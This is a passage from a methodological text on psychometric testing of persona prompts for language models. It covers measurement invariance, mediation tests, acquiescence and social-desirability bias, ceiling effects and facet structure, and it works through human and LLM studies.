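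The larger problem is that the share depends on the choice of anchors. If item five is the anchor in pattern B, the trait contributes 9.00 points to a total rise of 3.80, a net share of 237%. If pattern C came from a general push towards agreement, the true share is zero, not 80% or more. No calculation from these five shifts can rule this out, because the share depends on the assumption used to fix the trait shift. Researchers should therefore always report the share with the anchors used and the range that other plausible anchors would give. For a confidence interval, they can bootstrap whole descriptions and repeat the anchor selection in every round.

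The share also depends on the choice of items. Adding a second item like item five to pattern B would lower the net share from 80% to 69%, even if the persona worked the same way. A share from a 300-item inventory is therefore not comparable with one from a ten-item scale, and a researcher who compares several personas should give them all the same items.

Using the total score in place of the latent trait misstates how much of the manipulation's effect is direct, because the score contains measurement error. Controlling for the score removes only part of the trait's influence, and the rest looks like a direct effect. Scores also understate trait shifts measured in standard deviations. The observed shift equals the true shift times the square root of the scale's reliability, so a shift of 1.00 appears as 0.90 if the reliability is 0.81. Gilbert found in *How Measurement Affects Causal Inference*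 that this shrinkage mattered more than how researchers weighted the items when calculating the score, and that a standard correction for measurement error removes it.

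## Comparing the measurement model across conditions

The MIMIC model fits one measurement model to all respondents, with direct effects added where needed. It assumes that the loadings and error variances are the same in both conditions unless the analyst includes extra terms. The analyst can test this assumption with a multi-group factor model, by fitting the one-factor model in each condition separately and then testing which parameters can be held equal across conditions. Psychometricians mostly use this procedure to find out whether a test works the same way for men and women, or in different countries. If it does, the test has measurement invariance across those groups.

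### The definition and the ladder

Wicherts, Dolan and Hessen (2005), in *Stereotype Threat and Group Differences in Test Performance*, define invariance by an equation that applies to experimental conditions as well as to existing groups. In the notation used here, it is

f(x | η, T) = f(x | η)

The left side is the distribution of answers among respondents in condition T with trait level η. The right side is the distribution among all respondents with that trait level. If the two are equal, two equally extraverted respondents have the same chance of giving each answer, even if only one of them received a persona prompt.

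VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's structural model requires every outside variable to be related to the items only through the trait, and the manipulation is one such variable. If the manipulation affects the items only through the trait, measurement invariance must hold across conditions.

Researchers test invariance in steps, adding a new restriction each time.

| Step | What must be the same in every condition | What a failure suggests about the manipulation |
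|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | It split the trait, or gave some items an additional common cause |
| Metric | Loadings | Its direct effect on an item depends on the respondent's trait level |
| Scalar | Intercepts | It moves an item by a fixed amount that the trait doesn't explain |
| Strict | Residual variances (the variances of the errors) | Its direct effect varies between respondents for other reasons, or it made answers more or less noisy |

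The metric step allows the trait's variance to differ between conditions. A strong persona can cause such a difference, so the analyst should set the variance to 1 only in the control condition and estimate it in the other. The metric step then tests whether the loadings have the same ratios to one another in both conditions.

A single word in a prompt can cause a failure at any step, depending on how its effect varies across characters. For example, "talkative" might directly raise items four and five of the five-item scale by an average of 0.5. If the effect is the same for every character, only the two items' intercepts change. If it is larger for introverts than for extraverts, their loadings also fall. The effect might also vary for reasons unrelated to extraversion, with a standard deviation of 0.5, which adds 0.25 to each item's residual variance. If the two items rise together, this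 variation also raises their covariance by 0.25, from 0.20 to 0.45, and one factor may no longer fit the manipulated condition. Wicherts and colleagues derive these consequences by imagining an extra, unmeasured factor that carries the manipulation's direct effects.

Answers that pile up at the end of the scale can change the loadings and intercepts, so a failure of invariance is not always due to a direct effect of the manipulation on an item.

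### How to judge the fit

Each model is a restricted version of the one before it, so the increase in χ² tests the restrictions just added. With d items and p conditions, equal loadings and equal intercepts each add (d−1)(p−1) degrees of freedom, and equal residual variances add d(p−1). For five items and two conditions, the three tests have 4, 4 and 5 degrees of freedom.

When a step fails, most analysts look at the modification indices, which estimate how much χ² would fall if one parameter could differ between conditions. They free the parameter with the highest index and continue, which gives *partial* invariance. This search carries the same risk as the search for direct effects in a MIMIC model, because analysts select and test parameters on the same data. Wicherts and colleagues add that the results of later steps can depend on which parameters were freed earlier.

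Because χ² is very sensitive in large samples, researchers also use approximate measures of fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) runs from 0 to 1 and compares the model with one in which the items are unrelated. By a common rule of thumb, a good model has a CFI above 0.95 and an RMSEA below 0.06. Many researchers also accept a step if it lowers the CFI by no more than 0.01. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* (2025) compared supervised and unsupervised test-takers. Its short-term memory test narrowly passed the metric step, where the CFI fell by 0.010, but failed the scalar step, where it fell by 0.043. The researchers had to free 6 of 27 intercepts to reach an acceptable fit, more than their limit of 20%.

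The CFI can be too lenient. *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* (2024) discusses an experiment in which some people answered questions about the meaning of life and others answered the same kind of questions about the meaning of "gavagai", a nonsense word. Everyone also completed a scale on belief in free will. The analysis treated the two meaning questionnaires as one, so invariance should have failed. In data from 1,500 people, requiring equal loadings and intercepts lowered the CFI only from 0.983 to 0.977. A researcher who stopped there and used the 0.01 rule would have concluded that the two questionnaires measured the same thing. But χ² rose by 87 on 16 degrees of freedom, where 26 would have been significant at the 5% level. Requiring equal residual variances raised χ² by another 680 and lowered the CFI to 0.922.

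A large difference on one item can also have little effect on the CFI when many other items fit, so it is best to report the estimated differences in loadings and intercepts alongside either measure.

### What random assignment adds

If a scale fails an invariance test between men and women, the cause could be any difference between them, such as schooling or interests. Random assignment ensures that, apart from chance differences, both conditions start with the same measurement model, so a failure too large to be due to chance must come from the manipulation.

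A language model allows an even closer comparison, because the researcher can use the same background descriptions in both conditions. The standard multi-group model assumes independent groups, so for these paired answers the researcher can instead use the model for comparing two time points. It has one factor for the control answers and another for the manipulated answers, and the two factors can correlate. Each item's errors can also correlate across conditions, because a character who enjoys parties for some reason unrelated to extraversion will probably do so in both. The researcher then tests whether the loadings, intercepts and residual variances are equal across the two conditions.

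Wicherts and colleagues also tested whether the average trait level was the same in both conditions. They expected it to be, because a few sentences before a test shouldn't change anybody's ability. A researcher using a persona prompt usually hopes to change the average, so the model should let it differ between conditions and estimate the trait shift.

Even if every step passes, random assignment doesn't show that the manipulation acted through the intended trait.

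### Three tests of one restriction

If the loadings are equal in both conditions, the scalar step tests the same restriction as the proportionality test and the MIMIC model. Let τᵢ(0) be the intercept of item i in the control condition and τᵢ(1) its intercept in the manipulated condition. Subtracting the item's control mean from its manipulated mean gives

Δᵢ = [τᵢ(1) − τᵢ(0)] + λᵢδ

In the MIMIC model, the item shift is

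Δᵢ = κᵢ + λᵢδ

The direct effect κᵢ is therefore the difference between the two intercepts. If each item has the same intercept in both conditions, there are no direct effects and the shifts are proportional to the loadings. Conversely, if the shifts are proportional to the loadings, some value of δ reproduces all of them with equal intercepts.

In pattern B, suppose item five has a mean of 3.00 in the control condition and 4.20 in the manipulated one. With the other four items as anchors, the trait rises by 1.01, which accounts for 0.40 of the increase. The remaining 0.80 appears in the multi-group model as a rise in the item's intercept from 3.00 to 3.80, and in the MIMIC model as a direct effect of the manipulation on the item. Both models depend on the choice of anchors, because the data can't show which intercepts stayed the same.

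The proportionality test also has the same degrees of freedom as the scalar step, (d−1)(p−1). The three procedures can still produce slightly different statistics because each weights the means and covariances differently.

They differ more when the loadings change. The effect of the manipulation on a respondent whose trait level stays at η is then

[τᵢ(1) − τᵢ(0)] + [λᵢ(1) − λᵢ(0)]η

This effect can be positive for some respondents and negative for others. If it averages zero, the item's mean doesn't change, so a test based on item means can't detect it. A basic MIMIC model can't either, because it has only one loading per item. The analyst would have to add the product of the trait and the manipulation to the model, whereas multi-group analysis routinely includes a test for changed loadings.

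If an item's loading differs between conditions, equal intercepts show only that the manipulation has no direct effect on the item for respondents at a trait level of zero. The zero point is arbitrary, so this result is not very informative. Analysts should therefore test the loadings before the intercepts and leave an item's intercept free if its loading differs.

### A changed loading without a changed mean

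Wicherts and colleagues used these tests to study stereotype threat, the idea that people perform worse on a test when reminded of a negative stereotype about their group. In their view, such a reminder lowers scores without lowering ability, so it has a direct effect on the scores.

In their Study 1, 295 Dutch secondary-school pupils took short tests of numerical ability, abstract reasoning and verbal reasoning. Of these, 157 belonged to the Dutch majority, and 138 had at least one parent from Turkey, Morocco, Surinam or the Antilles. In the threat condition, the booklet called each test an intelligence test, and pupils answered questions about their ethnic background before the tests. In the control condition, the booklet didn't mention intelligence, and these questions came after the tests.

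The minority pupils had these average scores:

| Test | Control (65 pupils) | Threat (73 pupils) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical ability | 4.88 | 4.67 | −0.21 |
| Abstract reasoning | 6.80 | 7.34 | +0.54 |
| Verbal reasoning | 5.37 | 5.56 | +0.19 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and two are in the opposite direction from what stereotype threat predicts. A researcher who compared only the means would conclude that the manipulation had no effect on these pupils.

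The loadings gave a different result. Among minority pupils under threat, the numerical test's estimated loading on the general factor was within 0.04 of zero (standard error 0.20), compared with 0.92 in the other three groups. Requiring equal loadings in all four groups raised χ² by 14.73 on 6 degrees of freedom (p = 0.023), and allowing this one loading to differ removed 9.99 of the increase. The residual variance of the numerical test was also higher among minority pupils under threat (6.33 compared with 3.47), and the general factor explained only about 0.1% of the variance in their numerical scores.

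Wicherts and colleagues suggest that the threat lowered the scores of more able pupils, who may care more about doing well, and slightly raised those of weaker pupils. If the loading falls from 0.92 to zero, a pupil one unit above average ability loses 0.92 points and a pupil one unit below gains 0.92. The average score stays the same even though nearly every pupil's score changes.

The evidence for this effect is weak. It comes from 73 pupils, and the researchers chose which loading to free after seeing where the model fitted badly. With three tests, a one-factor model has no degrees of freedom within a group, so they couldn't test the configural step. They also acknowledge that a change in the other two tests would be hard to distinguish from a change in the numerical one.

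Stereotype threat also has a poor replication record. Wicherts and colleagues cited two field studies that didn't find the strong effects of earlier experiments and three laboratory experiments that generally found no effects. Larger preregistered studies since then have mostly found small effects or none. Defenders of the theory responded to the early failures by arguing that realistic test settings probably create stereotype threat in the control condition too. Wicherts and colleagues tested this argument on data from one of the laboratory experiments, which had 86 Black and 86 White participants. Invariance mostly held between the two groups in both conditions, so threat probably didn't explain the difference in their scores. However, a sample of this size could miss a modest effect.

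Study 1 is therefore more useful for showing what a multi-group model can detect than as evidence about stereotype threat. A persona prompt could have a similar effect by making a language model ignore the background descriptions when it answers one item. If the persona's answer to that item were close to the control condition's average, the item's mean would hardly change, but its loading would fall towards zero.

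### Changed intercepts

Study 2 of the same paper reanalysed an experiment by O'Brien and Crandall, in which students took an easy mathematics test, a difficult one and a relatively easy "persistence" test. Students in the threat condition first read that the test had produced gender differences. Compared with women in the control condition, women under threat scored 1.81 points higher on the easy test, 1.18 lower on the difficult test and 1.13 higher on the persistence test. A fall in mathematical ability can't explain this pattern, because it would have lowered all three scores.

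Wicherts and colleagues left the women in the control condition out of the factor models because there were only 30 of them and two of the tests correlated negatively in this group. They compared the 28 women under threat with the men in both conditions. Loadings and residual variances could be held equal across the three groups, but requiring equal intercepts raised χ² by 16.38 on 4 degrees of freedom (p = 0.003). The intercept of the difficult test was 7.72 for the women and 9.05 for the men, and that of the easy test was 9.65 for the women and 7.48 for the men. These differences alone could reflect sex instead of threat, but the randomised comparison of the women's means connects them to the manipulation.

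In Study 3, 283 psychology students took four arithmetic tests. In the control condition, measurement invariance between men and women held at every step. When the instructions stated that women do worse on such tests, scalar invariance clearly failed (χ² increased by 22.42 on 3 degrees of freedom). The largest discrepancy was in the most difficult test, which asked students to continue series of numbers. Under threat, its intercept was 5.92 for women and 8.40 for men, compared with 7.19 in the other conditions. An ordinary comparison of means had not detected the men's increase.

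Wicherts and colleagues mention one case in which stereotype threat wouldn't violate invariance. Some research suggests that stereotype threat reduces working memory, which is closely related to intelligence. If it acted through intelligence itself, its effects on the tests would be exactly proportional to their loadings, and the data could pass every step of the invariance test. They consider this unlikely because the effects depend so much on the particular task. A researcher studying a persona prompt wants to test the equivalent hypothesis, that the prompt acts through the latent trait itself.

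### Manipulations with a known target

A manipulation with a known target is useful for checking whether invariance tests detect direct effects. *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* reports two such experiments with figural matrices, puzzles in which people work out the missing part of a pattern. Participants watched either a video explaining the rules behind the puzzles or an irrelevant video, then took a matrices test and other intelligence tests. People who had learned the rules did better on the matrices than their intelligence would predict. Invariance failed severely in both experiments, as it should when a treatment improves performance on one test without changing general intelligence.

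Two further experiments used training in growth mindset, the belief that people can develop their abilities. A twin study had shown that the training changed the amount of genetic variance in the mindset measure without affecting other variables. The measurement model was invariant between treated and untreated participants before the training but not after it. It was also invariant over time in the untreated group, but not in the treated group. In an analysis that treated mindset, grit and locus of control (how far people feel in charge of their lives) as indicators of one broader trait, freeing the intercept of mindset, the measure the training was designed to change, restored the fit. Freeing either of the other two intercepts didn't.

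These results are good evidence that invariance tests can detect a direct effect. The tests also passed before training and in the untreated group, so they don't fail whenever people answer a questionnaire. But none of the five experiments used a manipulation known to act only through a trait, so they can't show how often the tests pass when only the trait has shifted.

### How often ordinary comparisons pass

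Psychologists rarely run these tests. Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues (2023) searched 426 articles with open data for *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* and found 929 comparisons of scale means in 96 of them. The original researchers had tested invariance for only 4% of the comparisons, and Maassen and colleagues couldn't reproduce any of the reported tests.

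They then ran 174 new tests where the data gave enough statistical power. Equal intercepts held in only 26% of these, and invariance failed completely in 58%. In nearly half of the comparisons that failed the configural step, the groups seemed to differ in the number of factors.

So if a persona prompt fails the scalar step, that doesn't distinguish language models from people. However, the human figure is only a rough benchmark for persona prompts, because it includes comparisons between existing groups and between time points as well as between experimental conditions. Existing groups can differ in many ways unrelated to a manipulation. It would be better to give human participants the same instruction as the language model and compare the results item by item.

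### People who fake a personality

When researchers ask people to answer a personality questionnaire as an ideal job applicant would, the instruction works much like a persona prompt. Respondents have to imagine a kind of person and choose the answers this person would give.

Instructions to fake can change the measurement model as early as the metric step, which tests whether the loadings are equal across conditions. When researchers compared instructed faking with faking by real job applicants, both affected how the questionnaire measured personality, but only instructed faking made the loadings unequal. The applicants' faking must therefore have affected later parts of the model, such as the intercepts. Because their loadings were equal, the applicants' scores could still be useful for studying correlations with other personality scales, but their averages weren't comparable with honest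 ones.

*Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (2026) describes how faking usually changes the measurement model. Some people exaggerate more than others, which gives the answers an additional common cause. Someone who exaggerates a lot will claim to be more sociable, more conscientious and calmer, so correlations rise both within and between scales, and the questionnaire's separate factors become harder to distinguish.

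A *bifactor* model is one way to represent this. In the version described in *Disentangling Qualitatively Different Faking Strategies in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (2025), every item loads on a general "ideal-employee" factor, and the items of each scale also load on their own trait. Trait estimates from such models are less distorted by faking than ordinary scale scores are. In an experiment with a control group that used a model to separate trait variance from faking variance, only the trait variance predicted a real-life outcome.

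The same distinction could matter for a persona prompt that describes an extraverted person in flattering terms. Suppose one item loads 0.8 on extraversion and 0.2 on the ideal-employee factor, while another loads 0.4 and 0.6. A rise in extraversion alone would shift the first item twice as far as the second, while a rise in the ideal-employee factor alone would shift the first a third as far as the second. The model can estimate both shifts if the researcher includes items from other scales, such as conscientiousness, and both factors vary enough in the control condition.

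However, language models may not show the higher correlations that faking causes in people. Those correlations arise because people fake to different degrees. A language model might follow the same persona prompt equally closely for every background description, in which case the prompt would add no variation between respondents. A second factor would then appear only in the item means, so passing the metric step wouldn't rule it out.

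### Whether valid comparisons require invariance

There are serious arguments for comparing the means of two groups even when their intercepts differ, although many methodologists regard equal intercepts as a precondition. An average difference is well defined even when it is larger on some items than on others, just as the average effect of a drug is well defined when some patients benefit more. Invariance would guarantee the same estimate of the trait difference from any subset of the items, but this matters little if everybody uses the same fixed scale. An item may also behave differently across groups because of a real difference in the concept being measured. If one country's people are more satisfied with their past than with their present, removing the items about the past would change what the scale measures. The usual remedies for failed invariance, such as the methods for choosing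 anchors in a MIMIC model, also depend on assumptions about the direct effects, and a handful of items isn't enough to test those assumptions.

These arguments don't affect the test of full mediation, because full mediation is a causal claim. A researcher can report that a persona raised the average score by 0.6 points whether or not the intercepts are equal. But the claim that the persona raised the score only by making the simulated respondents more extraverted is also a claim about the individual items, and unequal intercepts can contradict it.

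The criticism does apply to the next step, where a researcher frees some intercepts and reports the size of the remaining trait shift. It also includes a warning that a successful invariance test can miss a response style that raises all the answers together, because the test is designed to detect effects that differ between items. This is especially likely when the loadings are similar and no items are reverse-keyed.

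### The language of the prompt as a condition

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) applied a related test to language models, with the language of the questions as the condition. They gave 102 models the 250 mathematics problems in MGSM in 11 languages, and 103 models a selection of 400 multiple-choice questions from Global MMLU in seven languages. Each model counts as one respondent, and the latent trait is the ability to answer correctly. An item's *difficulty* corresponds to its intercept with the sign reversed, and its *discrimination* to its loading.

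Translation might only lower the models' ability, in which case that single drop would account for the changes in all the items. To test this, Dhar and colleagues compared each language with English. Their anchors were the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages. They then checked whether the other items had become easier or harder than the change in ability would predict.

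On average, 48.3% of the tested mathematics problems and 31.8% of the multiple-choice questions showed significant DIF. On the affected items, the chance of a correct answer changed by about 38 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the item's difficulty. DIF was most common in Swahili, affecting 63% of the mathematics problems (the same as in Telugu) and 69% of the multiple-choice questions. A drop in ability therefore can't explain the whole effect of translation, and the overall accuracy in each language wouldn't have shown this.

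The researchers could test only the difficulties. On the mathematics problems, the agreement between languages was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The discriminations were so unstable that the researchers had no suitable anchor items for comparing them. In terms of the ladder, they tested the intercepts without having established equal loadings. The DIF test also assumes that every item has the same discrimination, so some apparent changes in difficulty may come from changes in discrimination.

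Their results come from comparing models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and the loadings within one larger model could be more stable. Even so, a researcher who tests a persona prompt should keep the language the same in both conditions.

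## What can imitate or hide a shift in one trait

A manipulation can pass every test described so far without affecting the trait at all. Suppose it acts on the items directly, and each direct effect is the same multiple of the item's loading, so that κᵢ = cλᵢ. The item shift is then

Δᵢ = λᵢδ + cλᵢ = λᵢ(δ + c)

which is the shift that a trait rise of δ + c would produce. If δ is 0 and c is 1, the trait hasn't moved, but the data look as if it had risen by one standard deviation. Statisticians call two explanations observationally equivalent when they predict the same data in this way. More respondents can't separate them, and neither can a different choice of anchors.

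For most manipulations this would be a strange coincidence. There is no reason to expect a drug's direct effects on the items of a depression questionnaire to be proportional to the items' loadings. The coincidence is much more likely with a language model, because it processes the instruction and the item together.

### Items that look relevant

If a prompt asks a language model to answer as an extraverted person, the model could adjust its usual answer to each item according to how relevant the item looks. Its rating of "I am the life of the party" would rise a lot, and its rating of an item about keeping busy would rise only a little. The items that look most relevant also tend to be central to the trait, and central items tend to have high loadings.

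Suppose that the items in the five-item example have the relevance ratings below, and that a prompt shifts each item by exactly its rating.

| Item | Loading | Relevance and shift | Shift ÷ loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The ratings correlate with the loadings at 0.8. Under the same assumptions as before, the loading-based test gives a statistic of 3.0 with 100 respondents per condition, well below the 9.49 needed for significance. With 500 per condition, the statistic is 14.9 and the test rejects full mediation. If relevance matched the loadings perfectly, the test would not reject full mediation at any sample size.

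Such a pass could be imitation, in which the language model works out separately for each item what an extraverted person would say, and the simulated character has no general outgoing state that connects the answers. But this judgement is arguably a common cause itself, because the language model applies one requested level of extraversion to every item, weighted by relevance. The one-factor model requires only that a trait be a single quantity that affects all the answers in fixed ratios.

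The better reading depends partly on where the control loadings come from. When a language model plays a shop assistant who organises street parties, it may infer how extraverted this person is and then answer each item according to how relevant it is to extraversion. In that case, relevance also produces the loadings, the persona prompt affects the items in the same way as the background descriptions, and full mediation would be a fair description. If the loadings have another source, such as habits that often occur together in the training text, then an item's relevance only happens to resemble its loading, and the two should differ on some items.

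A researcher can look for such items and compare the shifts with loadings and relevance at the same time, using the regression

Δᵢ = a + δλᵢ + bsᵢ + eᵢ

where sᵢ is the item's relevance to the prompt, a is a shift common to all items and eᵢ is what remains. If the trait mediates the effect, δ should be clearly different from zero and b close to zero. If the language model adjusts its answers by apparent relevance, b should account for most of the differences between items.

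The simplest measure of relevance is text similarity. Software converts the prompt and the item into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how close the lists are. The reverse-keyed item "I avoid parties" is close in meaning to "I love parties" by most such measures, so the researcher should give reverse-keyed items a negative sign.

Language models can also rate the items. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had two models rate the social desirability of 100 statements 30 times each, in random order. The two models' average ratings correlated at 0.993, and in a separate check on 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. For relevance, it would make sense to use ratings from the language model that answers the questionnaire, since its own judgement of relevance is the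 suspected cause.

The regression needs many more than five items, and it works poorly when loadings and relevance are strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard errors of both coefficients are 2.3 times as large as they would be with no correlation. If the researcher estimates the loadings from only a few background descriptions, noise in those estimates makes δ come out too small, and the regression attributes part of the trait's effect to relevance because relevance correlates with the true loadings.

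### Agreement with everything

A persona prompt may also change how a language model uses the rating scale. If the prompt makes the model agree more with every statement, it has changed a second variable that affects all the items, just as a trait does.

Meyer and colleagues separate the two with a simple model. An answer to item j by respondent i is

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θᵢ is the respondent's trait level and kⱼ is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. The response bias bᵢ is the respondent's tendency to answer towards the high or the low end whatever the item is about. A higher trait level raises the average answer to forward-keyed items, F, and lowers the average answer to reverse-keyed items, R. A higher bias raises both. Across respondents, their covariance is therefore

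Cov(F, R) = σ_b² − σ_θ²

or the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. A negative correlation between F and R means that respondents differ mainly in the trait, and a positive one means that they differ mainly in bias.

On the IPIP-NEO, this correlation was between −0.69 and −0.82 for the Big Five traits in people. In the 56 language models it was between +0.61 and +0.81, so models that agreed more with "I worry about things" also tended to agree more with "I keep my cool". Without the five models that gave every item the same number, the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74. Dropping the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation changed no correlation by more than 0.08, so the positive correlations don't seem to come mainly from language models' frequent misreading of negation.

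The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their bias was similar to the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on extraversion. The bias went in both directions across the 56 models, so a general tendency to please users doesn't explain it.

Meyer and colleagues found that the biases are stable within each model, in direction and in size, so a profile can be perfectly repeatable and still consist mostly of bias. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* found that repeated tests gave stable profiles that differed between models, which seems to conflict with this but is compatible with stable biases.

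The same arithmetic applies to a manipulation. Half the difference between the shifts in F and R estimates the trait shift, and half their sum estimates the change in agreement. If forward-keyed items rise by 0.9 points and reverse-keyed items fall by 0.3, the trait has risen by 0.6 and agreement by 0.3. With forward-keyed items alone, all 0.9 points would look like a trait shift.

This calculation assumes that all loadings are equal in size. If the forward-keyed items load 0.7 on average and the reverse-keyed ones −0.5, a pure trait shift of 1 raises F by 0.7 and lowers R by 0.5, and the formula wrongly reports a rise in agreement of 0.1. It is better to let the loadings differ and add a constant β for agreement:

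Δᵢ = λᵢδ + β

An ordinary regression gives δ = 1.03 and β = −0.02 for pattern A, and δ = 0 and β = 0.60 for pattern C, where every item rose by the same amount. Background characters can also differ in how readily they agree with items, which can distort the loadings, so the factor model in both conditions should include a second factor with a loading of 1 on every item.

### Desirable answers

Reverse-keyed items don't protect against socially desirable answering. A respondent who wants to look good will agree with "I make friends easily" and disagree with "I avoid contact with others", as an extravert would. In Meyer and colleagues' model, desirability therefore counts as trait variance.

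Language models do give socially desirable answers. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* varied the number of Big Five items in a prompt from 1 to 20. Scores moved towards the desirable end as the number rose, most clearly in GPT-4. Two of the researchers say in a Stanford HAI interview, *Large Language Models Just Want to Be Liked*, that the effect appears after about five questions, when the model can almost certainly recognise a personality questionnaire. Putting each item in its own prompt should therefore weaken the effect, but a persona prompt full of trait adjectives may still reveal what kind of test follows.

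Okada and colleagues measured how much desirability can shift the scores and tested a remedy. They gave nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 50 invented personas with known Big Five profiles. Each model answered as each persona twice, once told to be honest and once told to make the best possible impression. The models rated 60 statements separately on a seven-point scale. They also compared the same statements in 30 pairs, indicating which one described the persona better and by how much.

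The two statements in a pair came from different traits but were almost equally desirable. "Make friends easily" and "Get chores done right away", for example, both had a desirability of 8.07 on a nine-point scale. The largest gap in any pair was 0.18. If the wish to look good adds p points of appeal for each point of desirability, a comparison between a left and a right statement changes by

p(s_R − s_L)

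where s_R and s_L are here the desirability of the two statements. When these are nearly equal, the effect nearly cancels.

With separate ratings, the instruction to make a good impression moved all five traits in the desirable direction in all nine models, and all 45 shifts were significant at the 1% level. With matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 were significant. However, under honest instructions, the trait estimates from matched pairs correlated less well with the personas' true profiles, although most correlations remained above 0.50. This may be partly because 30 comparisons carry less information than 60 ratings. A non-significant shift among 50 personas also doesn't prove that there was no shift, and some of the models still showed noticeable effects.

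Researchers must match the two statements in each forced-choice pair for desirability. Li, Shi and colleagues had already given forced-choice personality tests to six language models in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, but Okada and colleagues point out that a model can still pick the better-looking statement if the pair is unmatched. Pairs can also introduce a bias toward one answer position. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the same position up to 91.67% of the time, and only averaging over 32 versions of the prompt solved this. At a minimum, the researcher should present every pair in both orders.

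Matched pairs could also make the mediation test stricter. In Okada and colleagues' inventory, 12 of the 30 pairs contain an extraversion statement. A manipulation that changed only extraversion should shift responses to those 12 pairs in proportion to their extraversion loadings and not affect responses to the other 18.

### The ends of the scale

Proportionality fails when answers reach the end of the rating scale. For example, three background characters might have trait levels of −1, 0 and 1. Their expected answers would be 3, 4 and 5 on item A, which has a loading of 1.0 and an average answer of 4, and 2.5, 3 and 3.5 on item B, which has a loading of 0.5 and an average of 3. If everyone's trait then rises by the same amount, any answer that would exceed 5 is recorded as 5.

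| Rise in the trait | Shift, item A | Shift, item B | Shift of A ÷ shift of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.67 |

Only the trait has changed, so the ratio should be 2 in every row, but the item with the higher loading shifts less. After a rise of 2, all three characters answer 5 on item A, so its loading in the manipulated condition is zero and the metric step of an invariance test also fails. The end of the scale can also hide a real direct effect, because a word in the prompt can't raise an answer that is already 5.

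Strong persona prompts quickly cause this problem. Under the highest prompts, GPT-4o's median extraversion score is 4.90, so nearly every item is close to 5, and the size of an item's shift depends mostly on how far below 5 it started.

Political scientists have argued about this effect in international surveys. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Invariance*, claim that much of the failure of invariance between countries has a mathematical cause. They argue that when countries' average answers differ greatly on a scale with fixed ends, the items can't relate to each other in the same way everywhere, even if everybody understands them alike. They also claim that such failures do no harm, because the scales still relate to other variables as theory predicts.

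Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor models for ordered answers already exist for dealing with answers near the ends of a scale. They also object that relations with other variables can't show that scores are comparable, because interpreting those relations already assumes they are. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, agree that multi-group factor models can mislead when the data violate their assumptions, but argue that a scale can show all the expected correlations and still be biased. In their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel and colleagues stand by the arithmetic and say they have proved it mathematically. *The Mismeasure of Culture* also opposes strict invariance standards. It traces them to concerns about fairness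 when selecting individuals and considers them mostly irrelevant to comparing societies.

Welzel and colleagues' arithmetic, illustrated in the table above, means that a failed mediation test after a large shift is weak evidence of direct effects. For this test, the arithmetic matters more than their view that non-invariance is harmless.

Models for ordered answers are a good remedy as long as some answers still vary. They can't recover how far the trait rose from an item on which every character answers 5, so the researcher should also use a milder version of the manipulation. Direct effects can still look like a trait shift in these models. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) simulated two groups answering eight items with ordered answers, and four of the items had different thresholds in the two groups. Average scores and a model that forced all thresholds to be equal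 gave biased estimates of the trait difference. A model that assumed equal thresholds only for the four unaffected items avoided this bias, but researchers may not know which items are unaffected in a real study, as they do in a simulation.

### Traits made of facets

Most broad traits consist of narrower ones, called facets. In the IPIP-NEO, each Big Five trait has six facets with ten items each. Items from the same facet correlate more strongly than a single factor predicts, so facets can cause the same kind of false rejection as similarly worded items.

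Suppose a scale has three items on assertiveness and two on sociability. Each item loads 0.75 on its facet, and each facet loads 0.8 on extraversion, so each item loads 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 on extraversion. The covariance is 0.56 between items of the same facet and 0.36 between items of different facets. A one-factor model fitted to these covariances gives loadings of about 0.72 for the assertiveness items and 0.59 for the sociability items. If extraversion rises by one unit, all five items rise by 0.60, and the ratios of shift to estimated loading are 0.84 for assertiveness and 1.02 for sociability. Because these ratios differ, the test rejects full mediation when there are enough respondents, even though full mediation is true.

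A manipulation can also move a single facet. A persona that raises only assertiveness by one unit shifts the three assertiveness items by 0.75 each and leaves the other two items unchanged. If the persona also lowered sociability by 1.5 units, the total score wouldn't change.

It therefore helps to test at two levels. The first test is whether the item shifts within each facet are proportional to the items' loadings on that facet. If they are, the second test is whether the facet shifts are proportional to the facets' loadings on the broad trait. With six facets and two conditions, the second test has 5 degrees of freedom.

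### Too little power and too much

The loading-based test has little power when items have similar loadings. The next table shows how many respondents per condition it needs for an 80% chance of rejecting full mediation in pattern C, where a push towards agreement adds 0.60 to every item. The calculations again assume that the loadings are known and that each item has a variance of 1.

| Loadings of the five items | Respondents per condition |
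|---|---|
| 0.65, 0.625, 0.60, 0.575, 0.55 | about 2,460 |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | about 160 |
| 0.8, −0.7, 0.6, −0.5, 0.4 | fewer than 10 |

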